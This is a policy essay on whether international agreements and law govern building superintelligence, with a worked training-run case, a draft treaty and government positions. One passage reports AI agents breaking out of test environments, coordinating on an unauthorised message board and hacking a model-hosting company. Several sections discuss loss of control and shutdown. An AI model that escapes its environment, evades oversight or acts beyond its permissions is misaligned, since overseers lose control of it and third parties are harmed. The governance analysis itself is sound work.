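*Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024 by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, counted the countries that took part in a sample of seven initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD Principles, the negotiations on the convention, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Only seven countries took part in all of them: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

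Those figures are now out of date. Bangladesh and Guatemala were outside all seven initiatives and have since endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Sierra Leone has signed the Paris Declaration, and Pakistan the Shanghai agreement. Including these newer texts would bring the count below 118, though how far below depends on how much the lists overlap. The gap is still large, since at least 104 of the UN's 193 members have not endorsed even the New Delhi declaration.

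Most of the newcomers have joined texts about cooperation and access to AI. These countries have gained a place in the discussion, but hardly any say over whether companies elsewhere build a system that could endanger their people too.

### Does wider membership mean weaker content?

The summit declarations suggest that more governments endorse a text when it says less about risk, since governments that disagree about a danger can still agree to leave it out. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU warned of catastrophic harm. About 60 participants endorsed the much milder Paris statement, and 91 endorsed a New Delhi text that doesn't contain the word "risk".

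Other texts don't fit the pattern of larger groups agreeing to weaker terms. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only eleven signatories, yet it is milder than the Bletchley Declaration. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which contains no known limit on AI capability. The UN resolution of March 2024, which every member accepted, calls for an end to the use of certain AI systems, and the Seoul leaders' declaration contains no comparable call. The largest summit declarations are also the latest, from a period when many governments had shifted their focus from safety to growth, so the size of the group may not be what weakened them.

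The Hiroshima Process allows a fairer comparison because both its smaller and larger groups deal with the same code of conduct. The G7 and the EU agreed that some ways of developing AI are "not acceptable". The Friends Group, which is about eight times as large, supports the spirit of that work and runs seminars. The larger group clearly committed to less, although it did not weaken the original text.

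For superintelligence, which countries join an agreement matters more than how many. China has signed none of the multilateral texts that describe models escaping oversight or promise ways to shut them down. The United States last joined one in May 2024, under President Biden, when it signed the Seoul ministerial statement. If the 26 countries behind the Call for Control agreed to ban superintelligence, the leading American and Chinese developers could still work on it at home. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by starting with the United States and China and adding other countries later.

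## A worked case: may a developer train a superintelligent system?

Suppose a hypothetical developer is about to start a training run of 10^28 FLOP and openly hopes that the result will be superintelligent. The run would take a million H100 chips about four months. The developer plans to use the system only in-house, and its own safety staff estimate a 5% chance that people would lose control of it.

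Four developers each plan to train a superintelligent system: a US company, a Chinese company, a French company and the defence ministry of another EU country. To test the agreements at their strongest, this case assumes that the US and French companies have made every voluntary promise open to them and that the Chinese company has made the Seoul commitments. It also assumes that the ministry's government has joined every text open to it, and that the Council of Europe convention is in force for the EU.

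Two of the five questions have the same answer for every text. No text uses the word "superintelligence" in the sense relevant here, and none forbids building it outright, expressly permits it or names a body to decide whether it may be built. The table combines the answers to the other three questions, on development, exclusions and membership. "No limit" means that nothing in the text would stop the training run or attach a condition to it, although national law still might.

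| Agreement | Covers training? | US company | Chinese company | French company | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Mostly no | US has only signed | China outside | In doubt | Exempt |
| OECD AI Principles | Yes | No limit | China outside | No limit | In doubt |
| Hiroshima code | Yes | In doubt | China outside | In doubt | In doubt |
| Seoul company commitments | Yes | In doubt | In doubt | In doubt | Companies only |
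| Summit declarations, Bletchley to New Delhi | In general terms | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| UNESCO and UN texts | In general terms | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Call for Control | In general terms | US outside | China outside | In doubt | In doubt |
| Paris Declaration | Yes | In doubt | China outside | In doubt | No limit |
| Pax Silica texts, US–China outcomes, Shanghai agreement | No known clause | No known limit | No known limit | No known limit | No known limit |

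It is unclear whether the convention covers the French company's training run, because the research exemption doesn't protect tests that could interfere with human rights. A 5% risk of losing control is a good reason to think this run could. But even if the convention covers the run, the company would only have to assess and reduce the risk, and it could do that and keep training.

It is unclear how the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code apply to the ministry, because neither mentions defence ministries. The companies' position under the code depends on whether a 5% chance of an uncontrollable superintelligence counts as one of the "substantial risks" it calls not acceptable. Most people would think so, but a developer could reply that its safeguards will reduce that chance before training ends.

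Under the Seoul commitments, the answer depends on each company's own threshold. If the US company had set its limit at 1%, it would have to cancel the run or break its promise. If it had promised only to avoid "unacceptable" risk, it could argue for or against going ahead. The Chinese company might have no published threshold for outsiders to compare the 5% with.

The shutdown promise in the Paris Declaration is hard to apply here, because staff who expect a 5% chance of losing control are in effect predicting that the shutdown mechanism might not work. On a strict reading, the companies should not start training until they have a better mechanism, but on a lenient one, an off switch that works on today's models is enough. The Call for Control is similarly unclear about whether the developer or the government has to prove its case.

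All twelve doubtful cells depend on the judgment of the developer or its own authorities, and none gives another country a way to stop the training run.

### The same run under the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bar a developer from training a superintelligent system. Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". Each party must also prevent anyone within its borders from doing so, and it may not allow activities that materially advance toward superintelligence. It must help, or at least not obstruct, other parties' reasonable efforts to prevent development in non-member countries.

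This is stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear-armed members promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. They also want to prevent anyone from building one by accident, so Article I covers steps toward superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft has the parties presume that any developer who exceeds the computing limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The developers in this case admit their aim, but the answer would be the same for one that described its training run as work on a coding assistant.

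| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The hypothetical run, at 10^28 FLOP, is 10,000 times the ceiling. It would also be impossible to carry out on unmonitored hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At that rate, the run would take 20,000 years.

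A developer might try to split the run into smaller stages. The lower cap on further training is meant to prevent large changes to existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Negotiators would still need to decide whether several stages below the cap count together, which the draft leaves open. Inspectors would have to approve every stage above 10^22 FLOP, and the agreement's technical body could pause any that showed worrying capabilities. The technical body could also authorise runs above the ceiling for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception.

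Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing power is an imperfect substitute because the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, to a third each year by an estimate they cite. If that continued, a result that takes 10^28 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over eight years, small enough to fit under the ceiling.

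For this reason the draft also restricts research. Parties may not allow anyone to carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited work, which could include work on much better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, but a computing limit would gradually stop working without it.

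The draft would change the result for all four developers. The American and Chinese governments would have to stop their companies. To do so, they would need national laws like the one Congress passed in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to US businesses. France would have the same duty if it joined. If it stayed out, its company would struggle to buy AI chips, because members would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

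The change is greatest for the defence ministry, because the draft has no military exemption. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, but the parties would still have to verify that nobody was using these sites for banned training. A government that wanted to keep its military computing secret would find this hard to accept.

### Force, withdrawal and the end of the ban

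If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII of the draft would let members sabotage a forbidden project through cyber operations, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is its weakest legal claim, because Article 51 concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one, however dangerous the result. Members could promise not to treat such strikes on one another as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

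The draft also gives most countries little say. As the first members of its Executive Council, the United States and China would both have to agree to any amendment. Other member countries could recommend changes but not vote on them. The council would therefore decide when to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for doing so, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but do not write them into the articles.

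That omission is normal. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out conditions that would end the treaty entirely. Finke points out that companies would work hard to meet the letter of any condition, while other groups might try to keep the limits after AI had become safe. The paper recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

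A country could leave the draft agreement on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Finke recommends only four months' notice for an agreement of this kind, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members might need to respond that quickly if a non-member started to catch up. The shorter period could make joining more attractive, but it would also allow the limits to end sooner.

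Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route. At one stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before agreeing to prohibit any. The American and Chinese governments would then have to give notice of the training runs in this case, but the companies would not need foreign permission. The two countries' current dialogue and incident channel are a smaller first step.

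### Is everything that is not forbidden allowed?

Without such an agreement, the answer depends on how international law treats silence. Lawyers usually begin with a collision at sea.

On 2 August 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* struck the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. Turkish officials arrested the *Boz-Kourt*'s captain and the *Lotus*'s watch officer, a Frenchman named Demons, and charged both with involuntary manslaughter (*What was the Influence of Cosmopolitan Law on the Permanent Court* recounts the case). France objected that Turkey had no right to try Demons. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

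France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it was enough that no rule forbade it. In 1927 the court sided with Turkey and held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. The judges split six to six, so the president's casting vote decided the case.

Lawyers have since read the judgment more broadly, to mean that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. On this view, the United States may let its company start the run unless someone can identify a rule against it. However, the *Lotus* principle applies to states, and a company's freedom comes from national law. The legal question for the three companies is therefore whether their governments have a duty to stop them.

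The judgment was stricter about action abroad. According to the passage quoted in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”*, a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. A government that sent agents to disable a foreign data centre would break that prohibition. The judgment therefore helps a country that allows a dangerous training run more than it helps neighbours who want to stop it.

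The closest modern precedent is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law "permitted" the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court found no rule that specifically authorised it and no treaty that banned it completely and universally. Under the *Lotus* principle alone, the lack of a ban would have been enough for the court to answer yes.

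Instead, they considered the general rules that apply to every weapon, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* records their conclusion that using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict. But they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The vote on that paragraph was seven to seven, and the president again broke the tie.

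The judges disagreed about what the undecided part meant. Gilbert Guillaume of France thought it implied that states could use nuclear weapons in such an extreme case. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, wrote that nobody should read it as suggesting that their use might be legal. He also thought the *Lotus* judgment belonged to an earlier period, when international law required less cooperation between states.

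Bedjaoui's warning seems right for superintelligence too, because governments that have never discussed whether to allow something have not agreed to allow it. But Guillaume's position would probably matter more in practice, because a government with no clear duty to stop a training run can let it continue while its legality is disputed.

The opinion also shows why customary law offers little help. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that arise when states consistently behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but the court found that these resolutions had not produced a customary ban, partly because several states still relied on nuclear deterrence. The case for a customary ban on superintelligence is much weaker, because the UN has passed no series of resolutions condemning it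 and several governments support the companies trying to build it.

The gap the judges found eventually led to a treaty. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) links the opinion to a 2016 General Assembly resolution and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty came into force in January 2021, almost 25 years after the opinion, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

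The General Assembly could ask about superintelligence in the same way. The UN Charter lets it request an opinion on any legal question, and no country can veto the request. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that it can answer a request even if the motives behind it are political. An opinion would not be binding, and the judges might again leave the hardest question open. Governments would still have to argue in public about whether they have a duty to prevent such a training run.

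### General duties that might apply

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the best case for such a duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though no treaty mentions it. Their argument combines precaution with the right to life and extends to harm that crosses borders.

The duty to prevent cross-border harm has the firmest legal basis. A state must take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, to ensure that activities under its control do not seriously damage other countries. The International Court of Justice confirmed a version of this duty for the environment in its 1996 opinion. The duty concerns a government's conduct, so a government can fail to meet it before any damage occurs, and may not be responsible for damage if it took every reasonable step.

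The duty might first mean telling other countries about the hypothetical run. In 2001 an international tribunal ordered Britain and Ireland to share information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant, because "prudence and caution" required it. Another country could make a similar demand about a large training run, which would be more likely to succeed than a demand to halt it.

Precaution is more controversial. Under the usual version, set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They cite its use in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, in food-safety rules and in EU health law.

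Courts have been more cautious. In 2011, the international seabed tribunal saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. Some scholars think it still applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues report these objections fairly, but the paper's main premise remains unproven.

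A weaker version, in which precaution helps to justify a government's decision to act but does not require it to act, has much more support. A country that banned the 10^28 run could use this version to defend the ban against a trade complaint. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. So France would have a good defence if it stopped its company, although it is doubtful that international law obliges it to do so.

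Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis oppose precautionary rules on AI, arguing that its benefits are certain and that experts disagree about whether it threatens human survival. McGinnis would wait until regulators know more. This is a fair objection to broad limits on ordinary AI, but it is less persuasive for the hypothetical training run, where the developer's own staff have reported a 5% risk and the system could exist before better evidence does. Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, still accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate.

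The right to life is the most usable route, because courts and committees already hear complaints that it has been violated. It requires a state not to kill people arbitrarily and to take reasonable steps to protect them from others. Only the second duty helps with companies, since human-rights law does not bind them directly.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect to dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs, requiring governments to regulate their licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues would extend this duty to AI, and the list would make a sensible outline for a law on very large training runs. The leading waste-site case, however, reached the court after a methane explosion in Istanbul had killed 39 people. The precedents are therefore less helpful for superintelligence than they look, because a judgment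 after the disaster might help no one.

### What a claimant would have to prove

A person who wanted a court to declare that a government must stop or regulate the run would face five main tasks.

1. **Show that the government owes the claimant a duty.** This is simplest for someone who lives in the country where the run takes place. For people abroad, the authorities conflict. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in 2017 that states can be responsible for serious damage beyond their borders. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear young Portuguese people's climate claims against countries other than their own.
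2. **Show that the danger is serious enough.** An older European test requires a "real and immediate" risk to life. The UN Human Rights Committee uses a wider one, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats even if nobody dies.
3. **Show that the government knew or should have known.** The staff's 5% estimate would be powerful evidence, if the claimant could get it.
4. **Show that the government did too little.** The claimant would need to identify a reasonable measure that it failed to take, such as requiring a licence or an independent safety review.
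5. **Show a connection between that failure and the danger to the claimant.** It would not be enough to show that AI in general is risky.

The declarations described earlier create no duties, but they could help with the third task because they can be evidence that a government understood the risk. Governments that warned at Bletchley of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI, including the United States and China, could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. The more recent calls for human control would help in the same way.

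The second task would be the hardest. Druzin and colleagues cite a survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, but they acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus. They also rely on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait islanders over 10 to 15 years. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. A government could make the same argument if superintelligence still seemed years away.

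An older case is even closer to a challenge against a training run. People living near a Swiss nuclear power station objected to the renewal of its licence and complained that they could not take their objection to a court. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them because they had not shown that they faced a danger that was specific and, above all, imminent.

The claimant would find all this easier if the developer had to prove the run was safe. Druzin and colleagues favour that approach, and a dissenting judge argued for it in a 1995 dispute over French nuclear tests, on the ground that the party creating a danger usually holds most of the information about it. But the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. States can reverse it by treaty. Under a 1992 convention on the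 north-east Atlantic, countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report scientific studies showing that it would do no harm. A similar clause on superintelligence would settle who has to prove what before a run begins.

Even a successful claimant would probably not get a ban. Courts usually let governments choose how to protect life, so the most likely result is an order to assess the risk and regulate the developer. The government could then license the training run under strict conditions, and would meet its duty if those conditions were reasonable.

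The claimant would also need a court that could hear the case. People in France could go to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the French courts. The United States has ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights but does not let individuals bring complaints to the covenant's committee, and China has signed the covenant without ratifying it. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another government would need a specific treaty to sue either of them there.

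The Council of Europe convention does not apply to the defence ministry, but the right to life applies directly because the ministry is part of the state. A claimant would therefore not have to show that the government had failed to regulate someone else. The greater difficulty would be finding out that the ministry was training the system.

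## Why governments have not taken up the question

Governments could spare a claimant most of these difficulties by writing an explicit rule on superintelligence. They haven't done so, despite their growing interest in AI. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, up from five speeches in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

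Governments have rarely explained why they have not addressed superintelligence itself. Britain came closest in September 2026, after more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Most other official statements are about global AI rules in general, so applying them to superintelligence takes some inference.

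### The American position

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI as such. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The administration's AI Action Plan later that year supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but said too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or been influenced by Chinese companies. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* quotes the passage.

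The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, gave the fullest account at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and isolates developing countries. He also warned that central control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. He preferred local rules for particular uses and sectors. That preference leaves little room for a limit on superintelligence, which would apply to a system's capabilities, regardless of their use.

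Brookings found it noteworthy that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The administration is evidently willing to sign international texts on AI when they impose no obligations on American companies.

President Trump told the UN on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that he likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and refused to "stifle growth", though he added that "we have to be careful". He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He had just renamed AI "super intelligence", so the speech doesn't show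 what he thinks about building superintelligence in the older sense.

Kratsios repeated the position at the UN Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration does accept bilateral talks with rivals, and it agreed on an incident channel with China that same week.

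### The Chinese position

China wants global rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should soon form a governance framework based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel and a greater say for developing countries. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Fu gave development and security equal weight. He asked governments to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that humans must always make the final decision when armed forces use AI.

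Much of Fu's speech was about access to AI. He said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He doesn't appear to have named one, but the American-led Pax Silica group fits the description.

Xinhua reports nothing in the speech about superintelligence or a limit on capability. China's position is easier to reconcile with a prohibition than the American one, because China accepts that global rules should exist. But China would probably make the same complaint about small circles if a few Western governments drafted a ban, and a framework that needs broad consensus could take years. China isn't known to have raised the subject when it led the founding of the new AI organisation in Shanghai.

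Russia's representative agreed that people must control AI but said that each country should decide on the controls for itself, which would leave nothing to settle through an international rule.

### Mandates and consensus

The table separates the reasons officials have given, mostly for their general approach to AI rules, from the evidence observers can use to infer a reason. A dash means that no government is known to have given that reason for leaving superintelligence out.

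| Explanation | Officials who have given it | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandates | Council of Europe drafters, on defence | No existing body has the job of deciding |
| Need for consensus | India and Russia | The New Delhi declaration, with the most endorsers of any summit text, omits risk |
| No agreed definition | — | Disputes over national bills |
| Disagreement over the risk | United States | Continuing arguments among researchers |
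| Competition between states | United States | American and Chinese absence from the autumn declarations |
| Access and development | China, India and the United States | The themes of the New Delhi declaration |

Limited mandates partly explain why governments have not taken up the question. The Council of Europe convention came from a human-rights organisation and the OECD Principles from an economic one, so neither organisation was an obvious place to decide how capable AI should become. But the AI summits had no charter restricting them. Their hosts chose what to discuss, and the Bletchley summit was about the danger from frontier AI.

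The UN Security Council might also have a suitable mandate. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council's meeting on 23 September was its first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. The obstacle is that any permanent member can veto a resolution. Governments also write the mandates of new bodies, and when they set up the UN's scientific panel in 2025, they decided it should not prescribe policy.

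The need for consensus is a good explanation for why the New Delhi declaration left out the question. Shortly before its release, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing it, Common Dreams reported. A host with that aim has good reason to omit anything that might discourage a country from signing.

That explanation does not fit the Paris Declaration of November 2026 well, because the nine governments that signed it set no limit even without the United States, China or Russia. Seven weeks earlier, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had told the Security Council that AI capabilities must develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. That would be a real restriction if it became a rule, and France was hosting a meeting where governments could have made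 it one. The companies taking part may have mattered more than the countries, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft might not have signed a text that could halt their own projects. This is a guess, as the negotiations were not public.

### Does the lack of a definition explain it?

It is hard to draft a definition of superintelligence because a broad one would cover AI that people already use, while a narrow one might apply only after somebody has built a superintelligence. A bill from US senator Bernie Sanders ran into the first problem. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has those traits.

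Yet governments have used undefined terms elsewhere. They warned of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley without defining it, and the G7 did the same with "substantial risks". In the Call for Control, leaders asked states to meet when AI crosses "capability thresholds" that nobody has set. Even the Council of Europe's treaty leaves a key phrase in its research exemption undefined. A government willing to write "capability thresholds" could have written "superintelligence" and left the details to a technical body.

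The difficulty of defining superintelligence better explains the lack of a binding ban than the lack of a declaration. Governments can sign a declaration that leaves the term vague, but a company facing criminal penalties needs to know what it may not build. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by limiting computing power instead.

### Disagreement over the risk

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and so do researchers. Borenstein (2026) writes in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that a UN scientific report from September warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump dismissed such warnings in a speech. Governments that consider the risk slight may prefer to wait, and those that see no risk have no reason to discuss it.

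At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They have not agreed on how likely the harm is, how soon it might come or how much they would give up to avoid it. Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons. Countries accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because many of their leaders were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. Where that conviction is weaker, Finke expects governments to guard their sovereignty more closely. So far they have signed warnings about AI, which require nothing of them, and avoided inspections, which suggests that few of them are as worried about AI as Kennedy was about nuclear war.

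New evidence has changed this less than one might expect. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in detail that September, just as leaders were issuing the Call for Control. The leaders responded to incidents of this kind by demanding better testing and human oversight, but did not ask whether developers should keep building more capable systems.

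### Competition and access

The country leading a race has the most to lose from a limit. Trump's remark about winning is the plainest official statement of this view. Finke's analysis assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a lead small enough that the United States might fear any pause China could secretly ignore. China could see a limit as a way to keep it in second place. AP (2025) said the Paris summit exposed a three-way rift, with the United States favouring a hands-off approach, Europe tightening its rules and China expanding AI through state-backed companies.

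Governments with no frontier developer, such as those of Finland and Sierra Leone, are silent too. Competition doesn't explain this, because they would give up no lead by calling for a ban. They may think a ban without the United States and China would be pointless, or they may fear losing access to foreign models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the General Assembly that countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down" and that he favoured cooperation. Borenstein reports that other countries want to avoid being left behind in the American–Chinese race.

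The United States and China also offer other countries help with AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered developing countries help with financing American AI, along with technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. China offers cooperation and capacity-building through its Shanghai organisation. A government that wants this help has little incentive to ask the supplier not to build superintelligence.

Wider access to AI is compatible with restraint on superintelligence, however. Kenya and South Africa both backed the Call for Control. A clinic or farm that needs cheaper AI would lose nothing from a ban on superintelligence, unless the ban came with a computing limit so low that it also stopped more useful models. Countries that put access first could therefore support a narrow ban, though they have good reason to be wary of a broad one.

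### The case for leaving superintelligence out

Governments may be sensible not to address superintelligence directly if rules on risk and use can achieve the same result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If governments made this a legal duty and had an independent body judge the evidence, the duty would cover an unsafe superintelligence without a definition of the word.

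This is a good argument for a stronger risk rule than any that governments have agreed. The convention exempts most research, and under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. To show how fragile this arrangement is, Bilge and Miotti (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous. The company had recently announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. Bilge and Miotti work for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, so they are hardly neutral, but their example is directly relevant to whether self-imposed rules can be enough.

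A ban might also be impossible to enforce. Finke points out that unless countries can shut down one another's AI chips, their main reason to obey such an agreement would be to protect their reputations. Lack of enforcement alone has not deterred governments, which have adopted many AI texts that nobody can enforce. But secretly breaking a ban on superintelligence would be more serious than a company breaking a promise to publish a report, which deprives the public of some information. The country that cheated may end up with the only superintelligence, and the countries that kept their word would have no way to counter it. An effective ban would need good inspections, which governments have so far not offered.

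Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, makes a simpler objection: "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." This is legally wrong, because the Council of Europe's protocol on cloning forbids creating a cloned human being, and nobody had created one when states adopted it. The article's doubts about the danger matter more. It treats AI that escapes control and wipes out humanity as a staple of science fiction, and a reader who agrees will see no need for any rule.

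Kratsios's claim that safety policy entrenches established companies has some merit too. Large developers can afford compliance staff that a start-up cannot. A freeze at today's level could also keep the companies with the best models ahead until it was lifted, and the draft agreement would let the American and Chinese governments decide when to lift it. Developing countries might well see that as the rich countries' game that Fu complained about. But superintelligence could entrench its owner far more thoroughly than any regulation could. Yoshua Bengio, who also briefed the Security Council, named concentration of power as one of three major threats from frontier AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The risk of entrenchment is therefore a better reason to question who would control a ban than to oppose having one.

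Finally, talk of superintelligence may distract from harm AI is doing now. The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann, whom Borenstein quotes, thinks Trump and UN Secretary-General Guterres both oversimplified the issue in unhelpful ways, one by making it sound like science fiction and the other by treating it as no problem. Hoffmann would rather discuss which mechanisms keep powerful systems under control.

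Governments have limited time, but the agreements contain little evidence of a trade-off between addressing superintelligence and addressing present harms. The New Delhi declaration leaves out superintelligence and contains no firm rules on present harms either. The Council of Europe's negotiators weakened the duties on private companies, though nobody there is known to have spent time on superintelligence.

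Most of these objections are to a ban. They give governments much less reason to avoid saying who should decide whether to build superintelligence, or what evidence a developer would need before going ahead.

### The case for an explicit rule

People who want governments to address superintelligence ask for quite different things. The table compares five appeals, several of which have support from people inside AI companies.

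| Appeal | Main request | Effect on building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 | Depends on the lines chosen |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Prohibited until both conditions are met |
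| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Prevent fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it | Closes one route |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools to slow automated AI research deliberately | None directly, but could make a limit workable |
| Future of Life Institute statement, September 2026 | National licences before development, liability, a halt to recursive self-improvement and exclusion from markets | Regulators could refuse a licence |

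The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by CeSIA and The Future Society, has more than 300 prominent signatories, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. Its organisers distinguish between prohibited uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, and prohibited behaviours of AI systems. Two of their examples would apply to superintelligence while it is being developed. One forbids developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other forbids developing systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. A company could get around the first by authorising its model to improve itself. The second would rule out any superintelligence that could resist being switched off.

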